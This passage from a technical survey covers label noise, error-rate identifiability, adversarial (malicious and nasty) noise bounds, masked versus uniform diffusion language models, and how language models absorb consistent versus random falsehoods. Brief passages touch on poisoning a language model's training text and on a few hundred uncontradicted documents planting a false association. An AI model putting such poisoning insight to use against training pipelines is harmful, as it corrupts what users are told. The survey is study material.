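| 40% false positives, no false negatives | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 40% false negatives, no false positives | 0.18 | 0.83 |

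The reversals happen only on patches whose features leave some doubt about the label. If the features always determine the label, p(x) is always 0 or 1. A 40% false-positive rate then raises 0 to 0.4 and leaves 1 unchanged, so no decision changes. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier theory assumed such clear-cut cases, which ruled the problem out. Gaps that depend on the label don't change decisions in these cases either, because they only multiply the odds, and odds of zero stay zero. The exception is a gap that removes every example of one label, as when reviewers never record a failure.

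Even when label flips preserve the best decision, a learner has to be flexible enough to find it. Cannings and colleagues proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines still converge to the best classifier under symmetric flips, but that linear discriminant analysis usually does not. Linear discriminant analysis fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and draws a straight boundary between them. In their simulation, one class held 90% of the cases, and they flipped 30% of the labels. Afterwards, 27% of all cases were wrongly labelled as the smaller class and only 7% were correctly labelled as it, so the distribution fitted to that class mostly described members of the larger one. The method's error stayed above the best possible 7.0% even with large samples. When the classes are equal in size, the distortions balance and the method finds the right boundary.

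A learner that never sees a clean label can sometimes even gain from false ones. Lee and Barber (2022), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, showed that for symmetric flips at rate ρ, the expected loss on the recorded labels is proportional to

clean loss + (2ρ / (1 − 2ρ)) × loss on coin tosses.

At a 20% flip rate, the weight on the coin tosses is two-thirds. This extra term penalises confidence, which helps when a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, because the confidence of a logistic regression without a penalty would then increase without limit. But the share of flips that gives the best guarantee shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so the benefit goes to zero with unlimited data.

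Another kind of error, one that favours the likelier answer, can help even in large samples. Suppose patches of some kind work 60% of the time and reviewers mark them all "works". Then 40% of those marks are false, yet they make the right decision easier to learn than true marks would. Cannings and colleagues found that such errors can make a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate. However, the learner no longer recovers p(x), because it estimates that these patches always work.

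### Undoing flips at known rates

If the trainer knows *a* and *b*, they can train as usual and convert the result with p = (q − a) / J. In the example, this converts 0.58 back to 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3. Alternatively, the trainer can change the loss so that the model learns p(x) directly.

Fix a prediction, and let ℓ₁ be its loss if the patch works and ℓ₀ its loss if the patch fails. The trainer wants replacement losses, m₁ for a recorded "works" and m₀ for a recorded "fails", that equal the true losses on average. A working patch gets the mark "works" with probability 1 − b, and a broken one gets it with probability *a*, so the conditions are

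(1 − b)m₁ + b m₀ = ℓ₁

a m₁ + (1 − a)m₀ = ℓ₀.

Solving them gives

m₁ = ((1 − a)ℓ₁ − b ℓ₀) / J

m₀ = ((1 − b)ℓ₀ − a ℓ₁) / J.

Van Rooyen and Williamson extended this method from flipped labels to any label corruption that a linear transformation can undo. For two classes, that covers every case except J = 0, where the corrupted labels carry no information.

Suppose a model predicts that a patch works, each mark has a 20% chance of being flipped whether or not the patch works, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The corrected loss is then 4/3 if the mark disagrees with the prediction and −1/3 if it agrees. Its average is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0 for a working patch and 0.2 × (−1/3) + 0.8 × 4/3 = 1 for a broken one. These averages equal the true losses, although the corrected loss for a single mark is never 0 or 1.

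The price is variance. Subtracting one corrected loss from the other gives m₁ − m₀ = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) / J, so the two values lie 1/J times as far apart as the original ones. The variance at a given *x* is

q(1 − q)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)² / J².

For symmetric flips, *q* approaches one half as J shrinks, and the variance grows as 1/J², which is 2.8 when J is 0.6, 25 when J is 0.2, and 100 when J is 0.1. Correction removes the bias but cannot restore the lost information, so the number of labels needed to average out the noise grows in the same proportion. This agrees with the squared factor in the effective sample size.

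The correction for known gap rates is gentler. The trainer divides the loss on each recorded mark by the chance that reviewers would have recorded it. With recording rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the recorded shares of 0.27 and 0.21 become 0.3 and 0.7. The weights are all positive and grow only as one over the recording rate.

With the logarithmic loss, negative weights cause trouble in practice because ℓ₀ grows without limit as the model becomes certain that a patch works. If the patch is marked "works", m₁ contains −b ℓ₀ / J, so the model can push the corrected loss towards minus infinity by becoming ever more certain. Disagreement among many marks on similar patches prevents this, but nothing prevents it when each patch has one mark and the network can treat each patch separately. Feng and colleagues therefore leave this version out of their main analysis.

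Forward correction converts the model's prediction rather than the loss. The model outputs an estimate of p(x), the trainer uses the known flip rates to convert it into an estimate of q(x), and training fits the converted estimate to the marks. With unlimited data, this also leads to the true probabilities. Many researchers had blamed forward correction's disappointing results on poor estimates of the flip rates. Feng and colleagues tested that explanation by giving the method the exact rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled photographs. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell until it was no better than without correction.

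This happens because the model estimates q(x) as a + J × p(x). If a patch has a single mark of "works", the model fits that mark best by setting p(x) to 1, which makes the estimate as large as possible. The correction then has no effect. The guarantee for corrected losses requires many marks for similar inputs and a model that has to average over them. A large network trained for a long time on a finite dataset meets neither condition.

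Corrected losses also remedy only damaged labels. In *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023) showed that damage to the inputs affects both the loss and the set of functions the learner chooses from, and proved a negative result for loss correction in that case.

### When nobody knows the error rates

The blanks in a dataset can reveal how often reviewers skipped each kind of answer, but the recorded marks don't reveal how often reviewers flipped them, even if *a* and *b* are constant. Suppose the recorded share of "works" ranges from 0.2 for the worst-looking patches to 0.8 for the best. The features might determine every answer while reviewers flip 20% of marks, or the reviewers might be perfect and the features only moderately informative. Both explanations predict the same data, however much is collected. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification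 under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives a similar example and concludes that the rates cannot be identified without structural assumptions.

A common assumption is that there are some inputs, called anchor points, whose true label is certain. The recorded share is 1 − b for patches that certainly work and *a* for patches that certainly fail. If these rates are constant, a few anchor points determine the whole function. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls it standard to assume that the rates depend only on the class, and says this assumption has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between inputs. But Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, cite a statistical test developed by other researchers, which found that the class-only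 assumption does not hold in real datasets. They give the example of a blurred photograph, which people mislabel more often than a sharp one.

Once the error rates vary with the input, the learner has one measured number at each *x* and three unknowns:

q(x) = a(x) + J(x) × p(x).

Suppose reviewers mark 58% of the patches with long, confident descriptions as "works". If the reviewers are always right, the true fraction that work, p(x), is 0.58. If their only error is passing 40% of the broken patches, p(x) is 0.3. If their only error is rejecting 36% of the working ones, p(x) is about 0.9. Collecting more marks would measure the 58% more precisely but wouldn't show which case is true. The learner converges to 0.58 in all three cases, and in the last two it has learned the reviewers' errors along with the target.

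Im and Grigas showed that this limits every possible algorithm. When labelling errors depend on both the input and the true label, the worst-case error has a floor proportional to the average noise rate, and no amount of data lowers it. Anchor points do not remove the floor, because each one reveals the labelling error rates only at its own location. The simplest method, choosing the function that best fits the recorded labels, comes within a constant factor of this floor. In *Label Noise* (2024), Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for more than two classes and recommended training as if the labels were clean. They fitted a linear classifier in this way to features that a network had learned without labels, and got the best results at the time on a benchmark of photographs with real human labelling errors. Their theory supports ignoring the noise because no method can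 do much better in the worst case without further information, but the result may still be far from the truth.

According to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), label errors leave the best classifier unchanged if the error rate depends on the input but not on the true label, and stays below one half. For example, reviewers might mislabel 40% of hard patches and 5% of easy ones. If they are equally likely to err in either direction on patches that look alike, every probability stays on its own side of one half. The ranking can still suffer. A hard patch with p = 0.9 becomes 0.58, and an easy one with p = 0.7 becomes 0.68, so the learner ranks the worse patch first. The paper also identifies a narrower group of errors that preserve the ranking, some of which depend on the label as well.

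Other remedies add information. *InstanT* (2023), which presents a method for learning when only some examples have labels, includes a theorem that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the flip rates at a given input. The paper applies the theorem to datasets with more than three labelled examples per class, but the number three is easiest to explain with three reviewers who each mark every patch. Among patches that look alike, the shares with zero, one, two and three marks of "works" add up to one, so they supply three independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns (*p*, *a* and *b*). Two reviewers would supply only two. The method needs reviewers who err independently once the true answer is fixed, because if the same confident description misleads all three, their agreement looks like accuracy.

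Assumptions about where errors come from can take the place of extra marks. *MIND* (2026) assumes that a small number of error modes produce all the flips, each with its own fixed table of rates, and shows that the tables can be recovered under its conditions, though it notes that these may be too strict for complex real data. Trusted labels don't require such assumptions. A careful audit of 100 patches with confident descriptions would make it easy to tell apart the three accounts of the recorded 58%, under which about 30, 58 or 90 of the patches would work. But the audit would correct the record only for the kinds of patch it covers.

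### Errors and gaps chosen by an adversary

All of these limits take the error rates as given. An adversary who can introduce a limited number of errors can put them where they do the most harm, and learning theorists have calculated how much harm that is. They usually assume that a fixed rule determines the true label of every input, so that without interference a learner could reach any level of accuracy.

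Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. Each example has an independent chance η of falling to the adversary, who may then replace both the input and the label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless

η < ε / (1 + ε).

For nearly every class of rules, the error cannot fall below η / (1 − η), no matter how large the sample is or how long the computation runs.

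A simplified version of their argument uses 1,000 examples and a 10% noise rate. Two rules disagree only on one rare kind of patch, which makes up one-ninth of all patches. The adversary leaves about 900 examples untouched, and about 100 of these are rare patches with true labels. It replaces the other 100 examples with rare patches that have the opposite label. The learner then sees about 100 labels each way, and would see the same if the other rule were true. Whichever rule it picks, it may be wrong on one-ninth of patches, or about 11%. Random flips don't impose this minimum error, since for many classes of rules a learner can reach any accuracy at any flip rate below one half.

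*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) considers a stronger adversary, which sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. The error floor rises to 2η because flipping half the labels in a region is enough to hide the right answer there, as in Diochnos's poisoning example. With 1,000 examples and a noise rate of 10%, the two rules can now differ on 20% of patches. A learner that chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements cannot do much worse than this. The true rule disagrees with at most 100 marks, so the chosen rule does too, and the two can differ on at most 200 examples.

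The floor of 2η applies to learners that give one fixed answer for each input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that a learner can do better by randomising its answers. In the example, tossing a coin on the disputed patches gives an expected error of 10% under either rule. Blanc proved that randomising can halve the floor for malicious noise. For nasty noise, it lowers the floor to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed or if the adversary can change only labels.

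An adversary who can hide 10% of the labels, but not change any, can hide every label on a disputed kind of patch that makes up 10% of the data. Both rules then fit the remaining labels perfectly, and a learner that chooses the wrong one has an error of η, or 10%. If the disputed region were larger, some of its labels would remain visible, and any one of them would show which rule is right. The learner can guarantee roughly this error by choosing any rule that matches all the visible labels, since such a rule can differ from the truth only on hidden examples. Hiding labels therefore causes half as much error as flipping them, η rather than 2η. Guessing at random on the disputed patches would halve the expected error here too.

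The difference can be much larger for learners with limited computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a class of rules that each depend on a secret key. The key is encoded with an error-correcting code, and some inputs each reveal one bit of the encoding. A malicious adversary cannot choose which true examples to remove, but can add contradictory ones. If an input appears with both labels, the learner knows that someone has tampered with that bit. The bit is effectively erased, but the code can recover from many erasures. A nasty adversary can replace the true examples and flip the bit without leaving a contradiction. The codewords contain few 1s, so the adversary can change every 1 to a 0 and make all keys look alike. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient learner can succeed with malicious noise at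 some rate η, while no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate, or any other fixed fraction of it. The class is artificial, and the result relies on a known distribution of inputs. If the learner must handle every distribution, any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with a higher error. People who poison a language model's training text are usually closer to the malicious adversary, because they can add documents but not remove other people's.

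An adversary who hides every mark in a region does not need to know the answers there. The harm comes from missing evidence, and the learner can see where it is missing. Gaps that depend on the answer can mislead a learner even where it has plenty of marks. If 1,000 patches look alike to the learner, and 450 work and 550 fail, the right decision is to reject them all. An adversary can produce a tie by flipping 50 of the "fails" marks or by hiding 100 of them, and hiding 101 reverses the decision. If reviewers instead skip 100 patches without regard to the answer, about 405 "works" and 495 "fails" remain, and the learner still rejects. It also rejects if 20% of all the marks are flipped at random, which leaves about 470 "works" and 530 "fails". Hiding about 10% of the marks based on the answer can therefore reverse a decision that survives flipping 20% of them at random.

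## What does a model learn from masked inputs and from altered ones?

In training by reconstruction, the trainer hides (masks) some of a text's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or replaces them with false ones. The model then has to restore the original text, which serves as the label. Because the trainer controls the damage exactly, researchers can compare missing tokens with false ones on the same text and the same kind of network. In most of these comparisons, models trained on altered text predict language somewhat less well than models trained on masked text but are better at correcting their own mistakes.

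### What the model has to work out

If each word in the sentence "the patch fixes the bug" is one token, hiding the third word gives "the patch ? the bug", where the question mark stands for a mask, a special symbol that never occurs in ordinary text. The model has to supply the missing word and can rely on the other four. Replacing the third word with a random one might give "the patch sings the bug", and the model then also has to work out which word is wrong.

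Bayes' rule gives the best possible guess. Suppose the trainer replaces 20% of tokens with random draws from a vocabulary of 10,000, and let *c* be the probability of the visible word, judged from the rest of the sentence. Either the visible word is the original and survived, which has probability 0.8c, or the trainer drew it at random, which has probability 0.2 / 10,000, or 0.00002. The chance that it survived is therefore

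0.8c / (0.8c + 0.00002).

If "sings" has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there, there is only a 4% chance that it is the original. If "fixes" has a 5% chance of appearing, it is almost certainly the original. But suppose the random draw was "causes", which reverses the meaning of the sentence and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing there. The best estimate would then be a 98% chance that "causes" was the original. Random replacements teach a model to treat words that don't fit as probable errors, but it will usually miss a false word that fits.

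How much a model should discount the words it sees depends on how many have been replaced. With 20% of tokens replaced, a word is more likely false than true only if its probability in context is below 1 in 40,000. With 80% replaced, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,500, and the context is less reliable because the neighbouring words are more likely to be false too.

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, point out that a list of the false tokens would turn this task into the masked one, because the model could ignore those tokens and fill the gaps. Restoring altered text is therefore at least as hard as restoring masked text, for the same reason that flips cost more than erasures.

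### BERT and ELECTRA

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a Google language model on both masked and altered text. They picked 15% of the tokens for the model to predict. Of these, they masked 80%, replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged. Masking all of them would have created a mismatch between training and use, because the model never sees masks in use. In their example, random replacement turned "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple". Since any visible word might be false, the model has to keep track of how every word fits its context.

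The mixture made little difference when the model was trained further on a specific task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.2% with the mixture, 84.3% with masks alone and 83.6% with random tokens alone. The mismatch mattered more when the network was left unchanged and its internal representations were used to find names in text. Masks alone scored 94.0, random tokens alone 94.6 and the mixture 94.9. The differences are small, but they suggest that some exposure to false words helps a model represent ordinary text, in which nothing is masked.

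In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect plausible false words. A small masked language model, the generator, fills in masked positions with its own guesses, and the main model predicts whether each token is original or replaced. If the generator guesses the right word, that word counts as original. With the same amount of computation, the method scored 85.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 82.2 for BERT. Clark and colleagues credit the gain to learning from all the tokens instead of the 15% that BERT predicts, so the result isn't clear evidence that false tokens teach more than missing ones. The main model's task is also easier, since it never has to name the original word.

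More plausible errors helped only up to a point, and the best generators were a quarter to half the size of the main model. Clark and colleagues suspect that a stronger generator makes the task too hard and forces the main model to use its capacity to model the generator instead of the language.

### Damage in many steps

BERT and ELECTRA learn to represent text, but neither was built to generate it. A discrete diffusion model learns to generate text by undoing corruption of every severity, from slight to total. The forward process corrupts a text gradually, so that the probability α that a token has kept its original value falls from 1 to 0. Masked diffusion replaces the other tokens with masks, while uniform diffusion replaces them with random draws from the vocabulary.

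| Share of tokens kept (α) | Masked diffusion | Uniform diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the patch fixes the bug | the patch fixes the bug |
| 0.8 | the patch ? the bug | the patch sings the bug |
| 0.4 | the ? ? the ? | the onion sings the river |
| 0 | ? ? ? ? ? | seven onion blue of river |

During training, the model is given texts from random points in this process and predicts the original tokens. To generate text, it runs the process backwards. A masked model starts from a row of masks and fills in a few at each step. Each token changes only once, from a mask to a word, so the model can't revise it later. A uniform model starts from random words and can change any of them at any step.

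*Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (Austin, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) compared masked and uniform diffusion models on text. It was the first demonstration of discrete diffusion with a large vocabulary, though others had already defined the method. On a dataset of English sentences, the masked model reached a perplexity of 76.9 and the uniform model 137.9, a gap of about 0.84 bits per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. An ordinary left-to-right autoregressive model of the same size reached 43.6. On a dataset of single characters, the masked model needed 1.45 bits per character and the uniform model 1.61.

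Austin and colleagues also tried replacing tokens with similar ones instead of random ones. To their surprise, perplexity on the English sentences rose to 149.5. This may be partly because similar words are harder to recognise as false, although on single characters the model trained with similar replacements did slightly better than the one trained with random replacements.

### Learning to correct mistakes

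Mixing the two kinds of noise reduces accuracy much less. In *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained small models on masks plus a share of random tokens that peaked halfway through the process. Perplexity was 23.05 with no random tokens, 23.67 with a peak of 10% and 24.38 with a peak of 20%. In their first attempt, the same three settings gave 24.36, 26.88 and 28.22. Most of the improvement came from reweighting the loss across noise levels and kinds of token, so the original training method had caused part of the drop in accuracy that seemed to come from false tokens.

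They then tested whether the models could correct finished texts. They gave each text back to the model, sampled every token again, and kept only the change to which the model assigned the highest probability, repeating this until the text stopped changing. Models trained with random tokens improved their texts by up to 55%, measured by the perplexity that a stronger language model assigned to the texts. A model trained almost entirely on masks changed just as many tokens but improved its texts only slightly. Even that improvement probably came from the roughly 10 random tokens that a numerical safeguard had let into each training batch of 262,144 tokens. An ordinary masked model, trained without any random tokens, made its texts worse.

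Training on false tokens also helped before any correction. When small models wrote in only 32 steps, the stronger model assigned a perplexity of 387 to texts from the version trained with a 10% peak of random tokens, compared with 904 for texts from the nearly mask-only version. A model that writes several tokens at once will make mistakes and have to continue from them. Random tokens in training prepare it for this, whereas in mask-only training every visible token is correct.

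One of the texts the model corrected described Mexico City as the largest city in France, and the model changed "France" to "Mexico". In another, Alice has five apples, gives two to Bob and is left with none. The model had Alice give away all the apples, which makes the story consistent, but so would leaving her with three. The model has learned which words go together in ordinary text, which often but not always leads it to the facts. The quality measure has the same limitation, because it scores how likely a text is rather than whether it is true.

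Some models correct a wrong token in two steps, first turning it back into a mask and then filling it again. The model in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the wrong token in one step. In one example, "The Lions haveulhu a report" becomes "The Lions have received a report". At the scale of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this gave better text than earlier methods when the model wrote many tokens at once.

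Masked training may still give a model some ability to detect errors. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when some visible tokens were altered, a masked model of images and text assigned clearly higher probabilities to correct tokens than to altered ones, although its training had never included false tokens. This result does not contradict the failure of the ordinary masked model, because telling right tokens from wrong ones on average is easier than improving a finished text, where a single bad change can undo several good ones.

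Other researchers add a separate component to a masked model to predict whether each visible token is correct. *BackPlay* (2026) describes the central design problem as choosing which errors to show this component in training. Random words are easy to generate, but a model's own mistakes usually fit their context much better. A token counts as correct only if it is identical to the original, so a good synonym is labeled an error.

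### Does the gap close with scale?

Restoring altered text takes more capacity than filling in masks, so the disadvantage of training on it might shrink in larger models. Von Rütte and colleagues trained models on five kinds of noise, ranging from only masks to only random tokens ("uniform" noise). The uniform models' loss was 3.2% higher than the masked models' at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations of training, but only 1.7% higher at 10²¹. Given how fast their loss falls with computation, uniform models needed about 1.8 times as much computation as masked ones to reach the same loss at the smaller scale, and about 1.4 times as much at the larger.

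In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) found that masked diffusion needed about 14 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, and uniform diffusion about 23 times as much. Uniform diffusion therefore needed about 1.6 times as much as masked diffusion. This ratio agrees well with the earlier results, since the computation budgets lay between the two scales above.

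If the curves fitted by von Rütte and colleagues are extended, uniform models catch up with masked ones at around 2 × 10²³ operations. That is 200 times the computation used to train their largest masked model, and a small error in either curve would greatly change the estimate. Their largest uniform model, with 10 billion parameters and 10²² operations, followed the predicted trend, but they trained no masked model of that size for comparison.

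Loss is also an imperfect way to compare the two. Sahoo and colleagues warn that the perplexity of a diffusion model is only an upper bound, and that different kinds of noise give different bounds. They therefore also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and tested them on tasks. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the masked and uniform models were within about three points of each other, with neither consistently ahead. After further training on grade-school maths problems, the uniform model solved 65.8% of the test problems, the autoregressive model 62.9% and the masked model 58.8%. With 1,319 test problems, sampling error could explain the uniform model's lead over the autoregressive model, but not its lead over the masked model. All the models wrote their answers one token at a time from left to right, so the uniform model's advantage probably didn't come from revising its work.

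### The target stays clean

These experiments compare missing and false *inputs*. The model always has to predict the original text, so its training signal is true even when most of the words it sees are false. For example, the method in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) trains a model to fill in grids that must obey certain rules, using noisy versions of the model's own predictions as inputs. Many of those predictions break the rules, but the target is always the original, valid grid, so the model learns to correct its own mistakes.

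The best predictor still follows the original text when the trainer damages only the input, but it would reproduce the damage if the trainer damaged the target too, as it does with false labels. von Rütte and colleagues proved that the mixture of masks and random tokens in their method does not change the best model that training could reach. The mixture does affect how hard that model is to find and how well an imperfect one handles errors.

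The damage in these experiments is also random, and the trainer knows exactly where it is. Neither is true of the falsehoods already in a corpus. If the original text places Mexico City in France, then "France" counts as the correct answer during training, and a model that restores the text perfectly will reproduce the error.

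## Which false statements does a language model absorb?

A corpus that contains a text placing Mexico City in France almost certainly also contains many that place it in Mexico. A language model trained on both divides its probability between the two answers according to how often each occurs and whether the errors follow a pattern it can learn. In small-scale experiments, models shift somewhat toward the truth when the errors are scattered, but only a little when they are consistent. A model can learn a false association from a few hundred documents if nothing else in the corpus contradicts it.

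### Random labels

A network can store errors without finding any pattern in them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the true labels of a set of images with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the random labels easily. The networks did no better than chance on new images, because the training labels contained no pattern that could apply to them. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still give substantially different answers on new inputs.

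Real datasets mix random errors with true labels. The usual view, which goes back to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), is that networks fit the regular examples first and memorise the exceptions later. Even many random errors may do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and still got more than 90% accuracy on the test images.

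This works because the random errors are spread across all the digits. If 100 random labels fall evenly on ten digits, each digit gets about ten, and the one clean label gives the right digit an eleventh. The network needs many more examples to detect such a small lead, but with enough data it learns the right answer. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks reach the best possible accuracy with unlimited data if the errors fall evenly on the wrong classes and make up less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in the MNIST experiment were wrong.

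Later work suggests that networks don't always learn regular examples first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some of the answers replaced at random. The networks fitted the false answers slightly earlier than the true ones. The same happened with a small network on MNIST. In both cases, every training step used the whole dataset. This may matter, because Liu and Lu suggest that a false label can then produce a larger correction than a true one.

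Liu and Lu also found that a network can learn a rule that its answers don't show. With 80% of the training answers false, the network's raw outputs were badly corrupted. But the weights of each unit followed a wave-like pattern, and when they kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, the network answered new problems almost perfectly. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports something similar in small language models trained on four-digit addition, which kept the mechanism for correct addition even while they reproduced memorised false sums. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), image networks trained on entirely random labels still learned useful features if the training included altered copies of each image, with only the last layers fitting the labels.

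### Two answers to every problem

Random labels poorly represent the falsehoods in a corpus of text, because people repeat many of those falsehoods or derive them from a shared mistake. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution, and trained language models on them from scratch. In one version, the incorrect solution contained a random slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, a single false rule produced every error of a given type, so a model might always see a(b + c) expanded as ab + c.

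Researchers usually test which answer a model favours by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. This overstates the model's preference for truth. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the training data are wrong, split evenly among 12 different wrong solutions. A model that only matches these frequencies will give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The comparison then favours the correct solution by 12 to 1, even though the model is just as likely to produce a wrong solution as the correct one.

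Krestnikov's remedy was to list every wrong solution that his generator could have produced and add up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong solutions).

A language model that matches the training frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many ways there are to be wrong. It is the counterpart of the learner that converges to the recorded share of labels.

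| Parameters | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Random errors: summed share of the correct solution | One false rule: summed share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution gets 59.0% of the probability when errors are random, 9 points above the neutral value of 50%. In the pairwise test, it is 37 points above neutral. The correct solution has no advantage at any model size when errors follow a consistent false rule. The false rule's solutions are slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability, so values just below 50% don't show that the models favour the false rule. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one gets 49.3% at 86 million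 parameters.

The smaller models' shares are low partly because of how the share is measured. Small models spread probability over wrong solutions they have never seen, and the summed share counts all of that probability against the correct solution. On a second corpus, where each problem came with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the advantage over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

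Vote-splitting misleads a researcher who wants to measure a preference, but it protects a user who sees only the model's top answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. Random errors do less damage, as with the random MNIST labels, because they are spread across many different wrong answers, and each competes with the correct answer separately.

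### Errors with a learnable pattern

A single false rule differs from random errors in several ways, so Krestnikov ran another experiment to isolate one of them. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus one of ten fixed offsets, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one. If that digit was 3, for instance, the answer might always be 20 too high, a pattern that a model can learn. In harder versions, the offset depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, or of all the numbers in the problem. He scored every version on problems that were not in the training data, against the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers.

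| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When one digit determined the error, the correct answer's share fell from about 5 points above neutral to about 7 below. When two or three digits determined it, the share was 49% at 474 million parameters. When the choice depended on all the numbers, the share was 54.8%, about the same as for random errors. This pattern is just as deterministic as the others, but no model learned it, which suggests that the effect depends on whether a model can predict the error.

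A share below 50% doesn't show that the models favoured the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still beat the wrong answer chosen by the digit, by about 65% to 35%. Together, the two results imply that the model put roughly 43% of its probability on the correct answer, 24% on the chosen wrong answer, and a third on other wrong answers. The model may simply have been less certain of its arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally competent.

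### Changing the mix, or removing the errors

Models favor a consistent falsehood much more often as it becomes more common in the training data. The smallest models assigned the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 53% of pairs when the two were equally common, 72% when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and 90% when they made up 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because one rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. But it counts how often the false solution is more probable, not by how much, so a small shift in probability can change the result for many pairs.

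Adding more random errors to the training data has less effect. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four random errors for every correct solution put 36% of its probability on the correct one, or 31% among solutions of equal length. Matching the training frequencies would have given 20%. Krestnikov concludes only that the truth's advantage does not shrink as the number of random errors grows.

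Models trained without any wrong answers show roughly what deleting the errors would achieve. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share is 97.2% without errors, 54.9% when half the solutions contain random errors, and 49.9% when that half follows one false rule. For these models, removing a falsehood works far better than relying on training to discount it.

The comparison only approximates the effect of deleting errors. Deleting them from a mixed corpus would leave the number of correct solutions unchanged, but here all the models trained on 500,000 texts for the same number of steps, so those with no wrong answers saw about twice as many correct solutions as the others. The share also measures only how the model divides its probability between the correct answer and a fixed list of wrong ones. The test covers only types of problem that the models had seen, so it would not show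 the harm from deleting every example of some type.

### Compression as an explanation

Krestnikov started from the minimum description length principle, which favours the rule with the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the data it fails to predict. One false rule takes little space to describe, while random errors have to be stored one by one. If training works like compression, a model should discount a false system more heavily when it takes more space to describe.

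Two experiments first seemed to confirm this, but the apparent preference in both came from vote-splitting, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. In one, the corpus's errors came from several false rules chosen at random. Using two rules instead of one raised the correct solution's success in the pairwise test from 47% to 79%, but the summed share stayed at 48%. In the other, the false rule used a table of between 1 and 64 offsets. As the table grew, the correct answer's share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but the summed share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov also withdrew his first version's claims that models put consistent falsehoods *above* the truth and that the advantage over random errors appears at every size.

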